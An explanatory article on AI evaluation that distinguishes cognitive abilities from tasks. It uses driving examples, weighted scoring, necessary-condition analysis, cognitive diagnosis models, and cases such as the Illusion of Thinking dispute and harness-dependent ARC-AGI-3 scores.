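# Cognitive abilities and the tasks that measure them in AI evaluation

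## What is the difference between a cognitive ability and a task?

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a task is a kind of problem with a way of scoring the result, such as finding a path through a maze or answering questions about a map. A cognitive ability, such as planning or spatial reasoning, is a property of the system that attempts the task. Evaluators can observe whether a system succeeds at a task, but they have to infer its abilities from what it does on many tasks. Published results are mostly task scores, although readers usually want to know about abilities, such as whether a system can plan, rather than whether it solved 78% of the puzzles in a collection.

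In driving, turning across oncoming traffic is a task once someone has defined success, for instance as clearing the junction without forcing another car to brake. An item, often called an "instance" in the literature, is one specific case of the task, such as one junction with particular cars approaching at particular speeds. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items from one or more tasks, such as two hundred of these junctions that every self-driving system faces in the same simulator. Performance is the result a system obtains on given items under given conditions. The definition includes conditions because the same driver on the same route may do better with a navigation device than without one.

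Spatial ability is a construct, a property that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from behaviour with the help of a theory. A driver uses it to turn at a junction, but also to read a map or load a van. The University of Exeter's *Why spatial orientation tests could improve safety assessments for older drivers* describes research, led by the University of East Anglia, which found that older drivers with worse spatial orientation ability have difficulty turning across oncoming traffic. This finding is informative only because the ability and the task are different things. If the researchers had defined spatial orientation as success at such turns, the result would have been true by definition and of no use to anyone who assesses drivers.

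### Instruments and constructs

*AI Evaluation* (2016), the written version of a 2014 lecture by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, distinguishes cognitive abilities from tasks in AI. It defines a cognitive ability as a property of individuals, including machines, that "allows them to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks". The word "cognitive" excludes the strength of a robot's motors and the energy they consume, but includes the control of those motors. In a car, deciding when to press the brakes is part of a cognitive ability, but the brakes themselves are not.

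He concedes that this may look like a mere change of perspective, from problems to systems, but an ability is also something the task requires. A system that lacks it does worse, although having it does not guarantee success. An ability is also general, since it covers a range of tasks. General intelligence would be the limiting case, an ability that covers all cognitive tasks.

Hernández-Orallo then describes tasks as "measuring instruments" and abilities as "constructs". Like a thermometer, a task can be built, described completely and handed to a colleague, and a flaw in it does not change what it measures. An easy set of junctions, for example, does not make anybody a better driver. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *From Tasks to Tests*, calls a precise definition of a task crucial for its use as a measurement tool. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains what this precision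 requires. The evaluator lists the parameters along which items vary, such as the width, height and wall layout of a maze, and the list is incomplete if two different items share all their parameter values. No such list defines an ability, so researchers have to form a concept of it first and then argue that particular tasks require it.

The wording above comes from the preprint, which, according to its first page, is "largely" superseded by a journal version. That version appeared online in August 2016 and in print in 2017, with the contrast now in its title, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence: from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement*. Hernández-Orallo's abstract keeps, word for word, the preprint's description of an approach that characterises a system by its abilities "rather than by the tasks it is designed to solve". His later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial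 intelligence capabilities*, repeats the contrast but describes tests, rather than tasks, as the instruments. The change is sensible, since one task can supply the items for many different tests.

### Ability, skill and knowledge

The OECD chapter also distinguishes abilities from skills and knowledge. Solving differential equations, programming in Python and playing the guitar are skills. Abilities are potential capacities, such as verbal or spatial ones, that allow an individual to acquire skills and knowledge and put them to use. For a driver, knowing who has priority at a roundabout is knowledge, and reversing into a parking space is a skill. Spatial ability would help a learner acquire that skill. Not every source separates the terms this way. The University of Exeter, for example, describes spatial orientation ability as "a combination of skills".

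A test can measure skills and knowledge without any theory of abilities. Phillip L. Ackerman, also writing for the OECD, describes the trade tests of the First World War, which aimed to find out who was already an expert mechanic, butcher or cook. The most successful versions required a hands-on demonstration. The tests were meant to place people who could do the job without further training, so nobody needed to ask what else those people might have learnt. A driving test similarly checks whether someone can already drive.

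Hernández-Orallo adds that in humans, abilities stay stable for much of adult life, whereas people learn, improve and forget skills at different times. This criterion works poorly for AI, because developers can easily adjust a model to do better on particular tasks. The order of dependence applies better. Skills and task performance must ultimately develop from abilities, although he makes an exception for those that someone has programmed in. For example, a chess program's skill may come from abilities that its engineers have and the program lacks.

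### A score belongs to a system and a mix of items

Tasks produce scores, and evaluators usually combine them into an average. Hernández-Orallo defines the average performance of a system as a weighted sum, which for n items comes to

$$\Phi = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + \dots + p_n r_n$$

Here Φ is the average performance, r₁ is the system's expected result on the first item, p₁ is the weight of that item, and so on up to the last item. The formula uses expected results, which are roughly averages over many attempts, because many systems respond differently each time. Each weight is the item's share of the total, and the weights add up to 1. The results must also be on comparable scales. If one item yields between 0 and 1 point and another between 0 and 10,000, the second will dominate the sum.

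The average score depends on the items and their weights as much as on the system. Suppose a self-driving system clears 90% of easy junctions and 30% of hard ones. On a benchmark with 80% easy junctions and 20% hard ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. On a benchmark with 20% easy junctions and 80% hard ones, the same system scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Quoting the 78% without the mix of junctions therefore leaves out part of what produced it.

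The mix can also change which of two systems scores higher. A second system that is weaker on easy junctions but stronger on hard ones scores slightly lower than the first system on the first benchmark and much higher on the other.

| | Easy junctions | Hard junctions | Score, 80% easy | Score, 20% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 90% | 30% | 78% | 42% |
| Second system | 80% | 60% | 76% | 64% |

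Burden accepts that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50%, but warns that both may be poor if the items were trivially easy. The table also suggests that, at least when the gap is small, a system that does better on one mix of items may not do better on another.

An evaluator could avoid choosing weights by reporting the worst result instead of the average, an option that Hernández-Orallo also lists. The score would still depend on which items are included, and a single harder junction could lower it. An evaluator could also give every possible problem equal weight. The difficulty is that, according to the no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results about search and learning methods, no method does better on average than any other under certain distributions over all possible problems. Hernández-Orallo rejects the inference that AI research is therefore futile,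 because the problems people actually face do not follow such a distribution; a problem and its exact opposite are not equally probable. Methods can therefore differ in average performance, but only relative to a set of weights that somebody has to choose and defend.

In practice, researchers have often chosen the weights loosely. Those who test a new algorithm on the UCI repository, a public library of machine-learning datasets, typically pick a few of its datasets, which makes the weighting "changing and arbitrary" in Hernández-Orallo's words. He notes that when the inventors of a method also select its test problems, the average may in effect be the method's best case.

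### Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation

Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does on the tasks that interest the evaluator. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to measure what the system can do or learn to do, and uses task results as evidence. Hernández-Orallo connects these approaches to rival definitions of AI. John McCarthy defined the field as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, so we would expect evaluators to measure intelligence. Marvin Minsky's definition, which most research has followed, is the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Under that definition, it is enough to check whether the machines perform the tasks well.

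Task-oriented evaluation was reasonable for specialised systems. Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, only played chess, and its makers wanted to know how well it played. Its results were a poor guide to performance on other tasks, even other board games. Computers passed the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but needed about twenty more years, and a completely different approach, to reach human level at Go, as the OECD chapter by Hernández-Orallo recounts. Hernández-Orallo still considers task-oriented evaluation the right kind for applications in engineering or medicine, where the job is known in advance.

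It fits less well when users decide afterwards what the system is for. In the preprint, Hernández-Orallo was thinking of assistants, cognitive robots and smart houses, which their owners would adapt to tasks that no designer had foreseen. Such uses have since become common with large language models. Burden gives the example of a user who wants a mathematics equation solved through poetry in Latin. Tasks combine in arbitrary ways, so no one can test every combination. The number of items needed for a given coverage also grows exponentially with the number of ways items can vary. If a junction varies in three respects, with ten possible values for each, there are a thousand items to test. Adding rain, glare and cyclists, with ten values each, raises the total to a million.

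*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) calls for descriptions of models that go beyond aggregated statistics on static benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the stronger claim that benchmarks have explained and predicted little about general-purpose systems, because results transfer poorly between diverse tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Burden co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement reflects one research programme more than a consensus in the field.

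The ability-oriented approach is meant to give a result that doesn't change when the mix of items changes. Burden, who calls this "capability-oriented" evaluation, suggests that instead of the percentage of mazes solved, an evaluator might report the largest size of maze that the system solves reliably. For the self-driving system, the evaluator would report the heaviest traffic in which it can still make the turn. Adding a hundred empty junctions to the benchmark would raise the percentage of successful turns but wouldn't change this figure. However, the evaluator must know what makes an item hard, and how that difficulty and the system's ability together produce success or failure.

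Hernández-Orallo judged ability-oriented evaluation to be at a very early stage in AI, for three reasons. The first is that general evaluation is more challenging. The second is that the evaluator no longer has a clear definition of the task, and must first conceptualise the ability and then find exercises that represent it. The third is that there had been few general AI systems, so task-oriented evaluation seemed sufficient. The first reason comes close to restating the problem. The third explains why researchers neglected the approach rather than why it is hard, and it no longer applies now that general-purpose models have spread. The main difficulty is conceptualising the ability. An evaluator can set a driving task without defining spatial ability, but to measure spatial ability they have to decide whether judging a gap in traffic, reading a map and remembering a route all belong to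 it, which no scoring rule can settle.

Hernández-Orallo argues that the planning competition, in which programs compete to solve planning problems, does not test planning as an ability. He grants that planning is more general than any single task in the competition, but says that the programs cannot determine when a problem calls for it. The organisers set planning as the goal, so the system never decides to use it as a resource. Similarly, researchers notice when an application needs planning and build a planner into it. A route-finding program, for example, computes a route when the driver types in an address. A driver who sees a flooded road ahead and realises that the route needs rethinking is using planning as a resource.

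This reply requires more than his definition does. A program that does well on many different planning problems seems to have a property that allows it to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. To exclude such a program, the definition would have to say that the range must include tasks nobody has labelled as planning problems, but it does not specify how wide the range must be. The stricter reading is more useful for general-purpose systems. A person who gives an assistant an unfamiliar job does not tell it which abilities the job requires, and a good result in the planning competition would be weak evidence that the assistant would start to plan.

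## Why is an ability necessary but not sufficient for performance?

Hernández-Orallo claims that abilities are necessary for the tasks that draw on them but need not be sufficient, and uses driving as an example. Driving well requires some spatial ability, but plenty of people with excellent spatial ability drive badly. There is therefore a reason to test drivers' spatial ability, but even a good test of it can't by itself show an examiner who can drive.

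An ability may not be sufficient because the task also needs other abilities. A driver who judges gaps in traffic correctly may still react too slowly to use them. Similarly, in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) describe someone with excellent spatial reasoning who cannot operate a car because they lack procedural memory, the memory for learned actions. A lack of knowledge or skills can also prevent success, for example if a driver doesn't know who has priority.

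The task may also need conditions that are not abilities. A driver needs a clean windscreen, enough time and directions they can follow. Hernández-Orallo points out that most IQ tests are designed for people who can read the instructions. Researchers who test animals have to use rewards instead, and the same test may need very different interfaces for a dolphin and a bonobo. An AI system needs a clear request, a usable interface, any tools the task requires, and enough room to answer. However well a language model plans, it cannot write out a 2,000-word plan if its output is limited to 500 words.

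Abilities can be hard to distinguish from conditions. Reading instructions takes language ability, but a driver who fails because the instructions were in Finnish may have good language ability. A practical test is whether the evaluator can remove the obstacle without changing the system. The evaluator can translate the instructions without changing the driver, but can't fix the driver's slow reactions by providing a different car. If the driver succeeds once the instructions are translated, the earlier failure is not evidence of poor spatial ability.

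### Two readings of "necessary"

Hernández-Orallo writes that "the ability is required, and performance is worse without featuring the ability", and sums this up by calling the ability necessary. The claim that performance is worse without the ability is weaker than the claim that the ability is required. If driving requires spatial ability, nobody without it drives well, but if people only drive worse without it, somebody who lacks it might still drive well because they are so good at everything else. For example, deaf people drive, although hearing helps a driver notice an ambulance.

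The research on older drivers supports only the weaker claim, because drivers who have difficulty with a turn may still be able to make it. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that no driver below some level of spatial ability makes such turns reliably.

The word "reliably" matters because success can come from luck. A driver who pulls out without looking will sometimes get across, and a random guess at a question with four options is right 25% of the time, so hardly any ability is strictly necessary for success on a single item. The claim is more plausible when it specifies how much ability is necessary for a given success rate. Vis and Dul call this necessity "in degree", whereas necessity "in kind" concerns only whether a condition is present. Their example is the level of intelligence that a specific level of job performance requires. A driver presumably needs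 more spatial ability to clear 95% of junctions than to clear half of them, so a claim in kind would omit most of what an examiner wants to know.

### Other ways of solving the task

Even a claim that a task requires a certain degree of an ability depends on the ways the system could solve the task. If a benchmark consisted of a thousand junctions, a program could store the right moment to turn at each one, look it up, and score 100% without any spatial ability. Any spatial ability involved would belong to the people who worked out the answers. Hernández-Orallo describes a real program of this general kind, which Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 for types of IQ question they had already seen. They insisted that the program was not intelligent, though with fewer than 1,000 lines of code it averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average.

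A system could pass a test on a thousand published junctions by using a lookup table instead of spatial ability, but no table could cover everything that happens on real roads. The claim that spatial ability is necessary is therefore easier to defend for driving in a city than for passing that test. Keeping the test items secret also makes a table harder to prepare.

*Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do* (Dul, Vis and Goertz, 2018) distinguishes between "locally" and "globally" necessary factors. Several combinations of factors may each be enough to produce an outcome. A factor is locally necessary if one of these combinations would not work without it, and globally necessary only if it belongs to all of them. For example, a human driver making a turn needs spatial ability to judge a gap in traffic, but a car that receives a signal from a roadside sensor when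 the road is clear can make the same turn without judging any gap. Spatial ability is therefore locally necessary, for drivers who rely on their own view of the road, but not globally necessary for making the turn.

It is risky to assume that a machine needs the same abilities for a task as a person does. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, while current AI systems often succeed through what the researchers describe as statistical pattern matching. Tools can also substitute for an ability. For example, a monitor that tracks the background state can stand in for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The model and the monitor together arguably do have object permanence, so evaluators have to specify whether they are measuring the model or the combination.

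### Demand, margin and the chance of success

To predict performance, an evaluator can compare the system's ability with the item's demand, which is how much of the ability the item requires. Prunty and colleagues rate demands from 0, where an item does not require the ability at all, to 5, where it requires a very high level. They estimate the system's ability on the same scale, so they can subtract one from the other:

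$$\text{margin} = \text{ability} - \text{demand}$$

A driver with a spatial ability of 4 has a margin of +2 at a junction with a spatial demand of 2, and a margin of −1 at a junction with a demand of 5. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched letter S, then converts the margin into a probability of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When an item demands only one ability, z is the margin plus an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. With an intercept of 0, a margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% at a margin of +1 and 88% at +2, and falls to 27% at −1 and 12% at −2. It never reaches 0% or 100%, so a small shortfall makes failure more likely without ruling out success, but at a margin of −5 the chance is below 1%.

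The curve shows how much of an ability is necessary for a given success rate. If nothing else affects the result, a driver needs a spatial ability of at least 4 to clear 88% of junctions with a spatial demand of 2. On real roads, other things do affect the result, and most items demand several abilities at once.

### Three rules for combining margins

When an item demands several abilities, z has to combine several margins. Prunty and colleagues start from a rule that averages them. For an item that demands K abilities, with margins m₁ to m_K and intercept α,

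$$z = \alpha + \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_K}{K}$$

Under this rule, a strength can offset a weakness. For example, someone who tends to forget what they meant to do later can compensate with structured planning. The opposite assumption is that only the lowest margin matters, so z is the intercept plus that margin. This fits the driver without procedural memory, who can't work the pedals however good their spatial reasoning is.

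The soft minimum lies between these rules:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau} \ln\left(\frac{e^{-\tau m_1} + e^{-\tau m_2} + \dots + e^{-\tau m_K}}{K}\right)$$

Low margins influence the result most because the exponential terms grow quickly as a margin falls. The parameter τ, which Prunty and colleagues call the temperature, controls how strong this influence is. The result approaches the average margin as τ approaches 0, and the lowest margin as τ increases.

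Suppose a driver at a junction needs spatial ability and reaction speed, and has margins of +2 and −1 respectively. With an intercept of 0, averaging gives z = 0.5, or a 62% chance of success. The weakest link gives z = −1, or 27%. For the soft minimum with a temperature of 1, the exponential terms are 0.14 and 2.72 and their mean is 1.43, so z is about −0.36 and the chance is 41%. The driver then practises until the spatial margin reaches +4.

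| Rule | Spatial +2, reaction −1 | Spatial +4, reaction −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 62% | 82% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | 41% | 42% |
| Weakest link | 27% | 27% |

Averaging fits the weaker reading of "necessary". Slow reactions lower the driver's chance, but enough spatial ability can always make up for them. A spatial margin of +7 would bring the driver to 95%, which is hard to believe of somebody who reacts too late. The weakest link fits the stronger reading, since practising any ability other than the weakest doesn't help. Under the soft minimum, such practice helps slightly, but no spatial margin would take this driver much past 42%.

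With the soft minimum, however, adding an easy demand can raise the predicted chance of success. If the junction demanded only reaction speed, the same driver would have a 27% chance. Adding a spatial demand that the driver meets with ease raises it to 42%, and with seven such easy demands it rises to about 75%. This happens because the soft minimum keeps the division by the number of demands that Prunty and colleagues use in the averaging rule to make items with different numbers of demands comparable. At a temperature of 1, z can therefore exceed the lowest margin by up to the logarithm of K, which is 0.7 for two demands and 2.1 for eight. This can almost cancel a small shortfall, but a large one still matters, since a margin of −5 leaves at most a 5% chance even with eight demands.

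There is little evidence yet about which rule real tasks follow. Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 because it worked well for recovering the known abilities of simulated systems, and they left testing on real tasks to future work. They also apply one temperature to every item, although they accept that some tasks let strengths offset weaknesses and others do not. None of the rules includes a term for conditions such as a time limit. If a system fails because its answers are cut short, the failures can only appear in the model as low ability or a low intercept.

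### The "and" model of cognitive diagnosis

Researchers in education have long used a stricter model of how abilities combine. It is called DINA, short for "Deterministic Inputs, Noisy 'AND' Gate", and is one of the best-known cognitive diagnosis models, which infer from a student's answers which skills the student has mastered. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) cites Haertel (1984) and Junker and Sijtsma (2001) for the model. In DINA, a student either has or lacks each "attribute", meaning a skill or ability, so there are no levels or margins. A table called the Q-matrix lists the attributes each item requires.

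The model predicts a correct answer when the student has every attribute on the item's list, and an incorrect one otherwise. Two parameters then allow for exceptions. As *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2021) defines them, the slip parameter s is the probability of a wrong answer from someone who has all the required attributes, and the guess parameter g is the probability of a right answer from someone who lacks at least one. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

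$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{with all the required attributes} \\ g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a junction requires good spatial judgement and quick reactions, with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2. A driver with both attributes clears it 90% of the time. A driver with only one or neither clears it 20% of the time.

The guess and slip parameters correspond to the two halves of Hernández-Orallo's claim. Every attribute on the list is strictly necessary if the guess parameter is 0, and all of them together are sufficient if the slip parameter is 0. A high guess parameter may mean that the item can be solved another way, such as by recalling a memorised answer. A high slip parameter may mean that the Q-matrix omits an ability or that the instructions confused people, and the parameter alone is not enough to determine which.

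Other models do not require every attribute. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) also describes DINO, which joins the attributes with "or", so that any one of them is enough and none is necessary when the list has several. This suits an item that people can solve in different ways. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a mechanics test, found DINA's rule too restrictive and uses a generalised version called G-DINA, in which single attributes and combinations of them can each have their own effect. The 2025 study of digital learning kept DINA because it is easy to interpret and extend and works with smaller samples. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a model, but they do not show that students need every skill on the list.

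### How a necessary condition appears in data

An ability can be necessary for a task and still correlate weakly with performance. For example, a scatter plot could show drivers' spatial ability on the horizontal axis and their driving performance on the vertical axis. If good driving requires some spatial ability, the upper left corner will be empty, because no one with low spatial ability drives well. The lower right corner may be crowded with people who have high spatial ability but drive badly for other reasons. These people weaken the correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

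Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, turns this observation into a method. The researcher draws a "ceiling line" along the upper left edge of the points instead of fitting a line through their middle. The effect size is the empty area above the ceiling line as a share of the total area the points could occupy. Dul notes that the line through the middle may be almost flat even when the upper left corner is empty.

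One of his examples uses the 342 applicants to Berkeley's graduate programme in sociology in 2009 and their scores on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test.

| | Score below 620 | Score of 620 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 1 | 34 |
| Rejected | 98 | 209 |

The programme rejected 99% of applicants scoring below 620, but admitted only 14% of those scoring 620 or above. Dul reports a high tetrachoric correlation of 0.6, which estimates how strongly continuous quantities assumed to underlie the two yes-or-no categories correlate. The ordinary correlation, calculated from the numbers admitted and rejected in each score group, is only 0.19.

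The student in the upper left corner is the single exception. A faculty member had vouched for that student's quantitative abilities, and the programme gave this more weight than the test score. A high score was therefore not strictly necessary, but applicants may still have needed the ability itself.

Dul calls a necessary condition trivial when almost everyone meets it. If the programme had required a score of only 200, almost no applicant would have fallen short. Similarly, all adult drivers understand that a car still exists when it passes behind a lorry, so a study of them would find no correlation between this understanding and how well they drive. Prunty and colleagues warn that evaluators cannot assume AI systems have such basic abilities, so a condition that is trivial for people may determine whether a machine succeeds.

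Psychologists have used Dul's necessary condition analysis to argue that one ability is necessary for another. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) concluded from eight studies with a total of 12,255 participants that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. In *Intelligence in childhood and creative achievements in middle-age*, Karwowski, Kaufman and colleagues (2017) compared intelligence at ages 11 and 13 with creative achievement at 52. The correlations were ambiguous, but necessary condition analysis gave clearer results.

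Feraco (2026) argues in a critical blog post, *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, that an ordinary correlation also leaves the upper left corner sparse, so a sparse corner may be misleading. He simulated data with a correlation of about 0.40 without building in a necessary condition. The average effect size was 0.20 with 250 simulated people and still 0.17 with 10,000. Dul's general benchmark classes effects from 0.1 up to 0.3 as medium, and his example of ambition as a necessary condition for sales ability has an effect size of 0.18, from 108 people. An effect of that size is therefore weak evidence of necessity.

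Feraco also found that the result depends on how researchers score the test. When he increased the number of response categories from four to seven, the average effect size roughly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.17, while the correlation barely changed. He asks whether these conditions are necessary "in the construct" or only in a particular set of scores. The reverse confusion is also possible. *NCA's statistics*, a chapter of an online guide to the method, includes a simulation in which a necessary condition produces a correlation.

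Successful cases are more informative than the overall shape of the plot. Dul recommends selecting them and checking whether the condition is present in each, because people fail both with and without it. A researcher would look for good drivers with very poor spatial ability, and even a few well-documented ones would be strong evidence against the claim that driving requires it. For AI, the search should include systems that work in different ways, since a car aided by a roadside sensor could fill the corner for good driving and poor spatial ability even if no human driver does.

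## What does success or failure on a task show about an ability?

When an ability is necessary but not sufficient for a task, a result on the task is only indirect evidence about the ability. A driver who fails to get through a junction may judge gaps well but have misread the instructions, and one who succeeds may have followed the car in front. To learn about spatial ability from either result, an examiner has to compare how likely that result would be with the ability and without it.

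The slip and guess parameters of DINA can turn this question into a calculation. Suppose that drivers either have enough spatial ability for a junction or lack it, and that half of them have it. With s again as the chance of failing despite the ability and g as the chance of succeeding without it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular driver has the ability:

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{1-s}{(1-s)+g} \qquad P(\text{ability} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{s}{s+(1-g)}$$

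| | s | g | Has the ability, after a success | Has the ability, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0.1 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Drivers know the answers in advance | 0.1 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Confusing instructions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% | 43% |

If drivers know the answers in advance, a success barely raises the probability above the initial 50%. If the instructions are confusing, a failure doesn't lower it much. Evaluators of AI systems rarely know s or g, and several disputes about AI abilities are about whether one of these values was much higher than the evaluators assumed.

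### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, what it does when tested. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues for applying it to machines. Only some failures are evidence of missing competence. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who doesn't understand a sentence in Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

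Any failure could be blamed on something other than a lack of competence, so researchers have to test that explanation. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax. Both experiments removed a suspected obstacle. The babies turned out to have some understanding of gravity, while Nim's continued failure made it more likely that he lacked competence in language.

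Firestone wants researchers to treat machine failures in the same way. Image classifiers make mistakes that look bizarre to people, such as labelling an overturned school bus a snowplow, and some researchers have inferred that machine vision works quite differently from human vision. He replies that people and machines face different constraints. A classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, for example, while a person can say that an image looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked like meaningless noise and made them choose from the machine's labels. The people's choices matched the machine's more often than chance.

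Evaluators can also give a machine a human limitation. Changes to an image that are invisible to people can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still work after the image had passed through a model of the human retina. These changes made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.

A fair comparison between people and machines sometimes requires testing them on different items. One study found that people suddenly stop recognising an object when they see too small a patch of the image, while classifiers' accuracy declines gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches through experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues instead chose patches that suited the classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

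These experiments give less reason to infer a deep difference between two systems from a strange mistake, but agreement slightly above chance does not show that the systems see alike. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an obstacle to showing an ability. Firestone treats limited working memory as a constraint on language use, which makes sense when testing whether someone knows the grammar. But a test of whether a driver can keep track of five cars at once is partly meant to measure memory.

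### Failures despite the ability

An auxiliary demand is anything a task requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, putting a sum into a story adds a demand for reading to an arithmetic test. Using larger numbers does not add an auxiliary demand, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested how such demands affect language models of different sizes.

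One of their tests used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the version with high auxiliary demands, a prompt asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and it had to answer 1 or 2. In the other version, the researchers counted a success if the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared answers that the model wrote freely with its choices between fixed options. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

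Models scored lower in all four areas when the auxiliary demands were higher, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between a small model and a large one. In the reasoning tests, guessing alone could produce a similar pattern, because a model that answers at random picks the right one of two options half the time but almost never writes the right answer when no options are given. The grammar test is better evidence because random answers would score 50% in both versions.

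Auxiliary demands affect larger models too. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a number for each colour. They had to produce the changed grid and state the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

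| | Text: correct grids | Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the puzzles were shown as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. For example, they often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture. Gemini produced the correct grid for only about 6% of the puzzles but found the intended rule in nearly a quarter of them, so scoring the grids alone would understate how often it found the rule.

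A public dispute in June 2025 was also about whether failures had exposed a missing ability or a flawed test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

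Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the models had to write out every move, so solutions to the largest puzzles would not fit within the output limit. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models did well on 15 disks. He also pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the study had counted them as failures. Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the objection about unsolvable items was sound.

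The objection about output limits explains less. A list of 1,023 moves takes about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), even at ten tokens per move. The experimenters allowed about 64,000, though that total also had to cover the intermediate steps. Writing a program also tests something different, because a model may remember the standard program for a famous puzzle without being able to carry it out move by move.

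Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for the solution in stages. When River Crossing was restricted to solvable items, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. Unsolvable items therefore largely explain the River Crossing collapse, but the Tower of Hanoi collapse was at least partly due to the models' limitations.

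Even the Tower of Hanoi result does not show that the models were unable to plan. If a model chose each move correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete all 1,023 moves without a mistake in only 36% of attempts. The puzzle therefore tests sustained accuracy as well as planning, and a single score cannot separate the two.

### One model under two sets of conditions

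In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests.

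With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compressed long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remained when the settings matched. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

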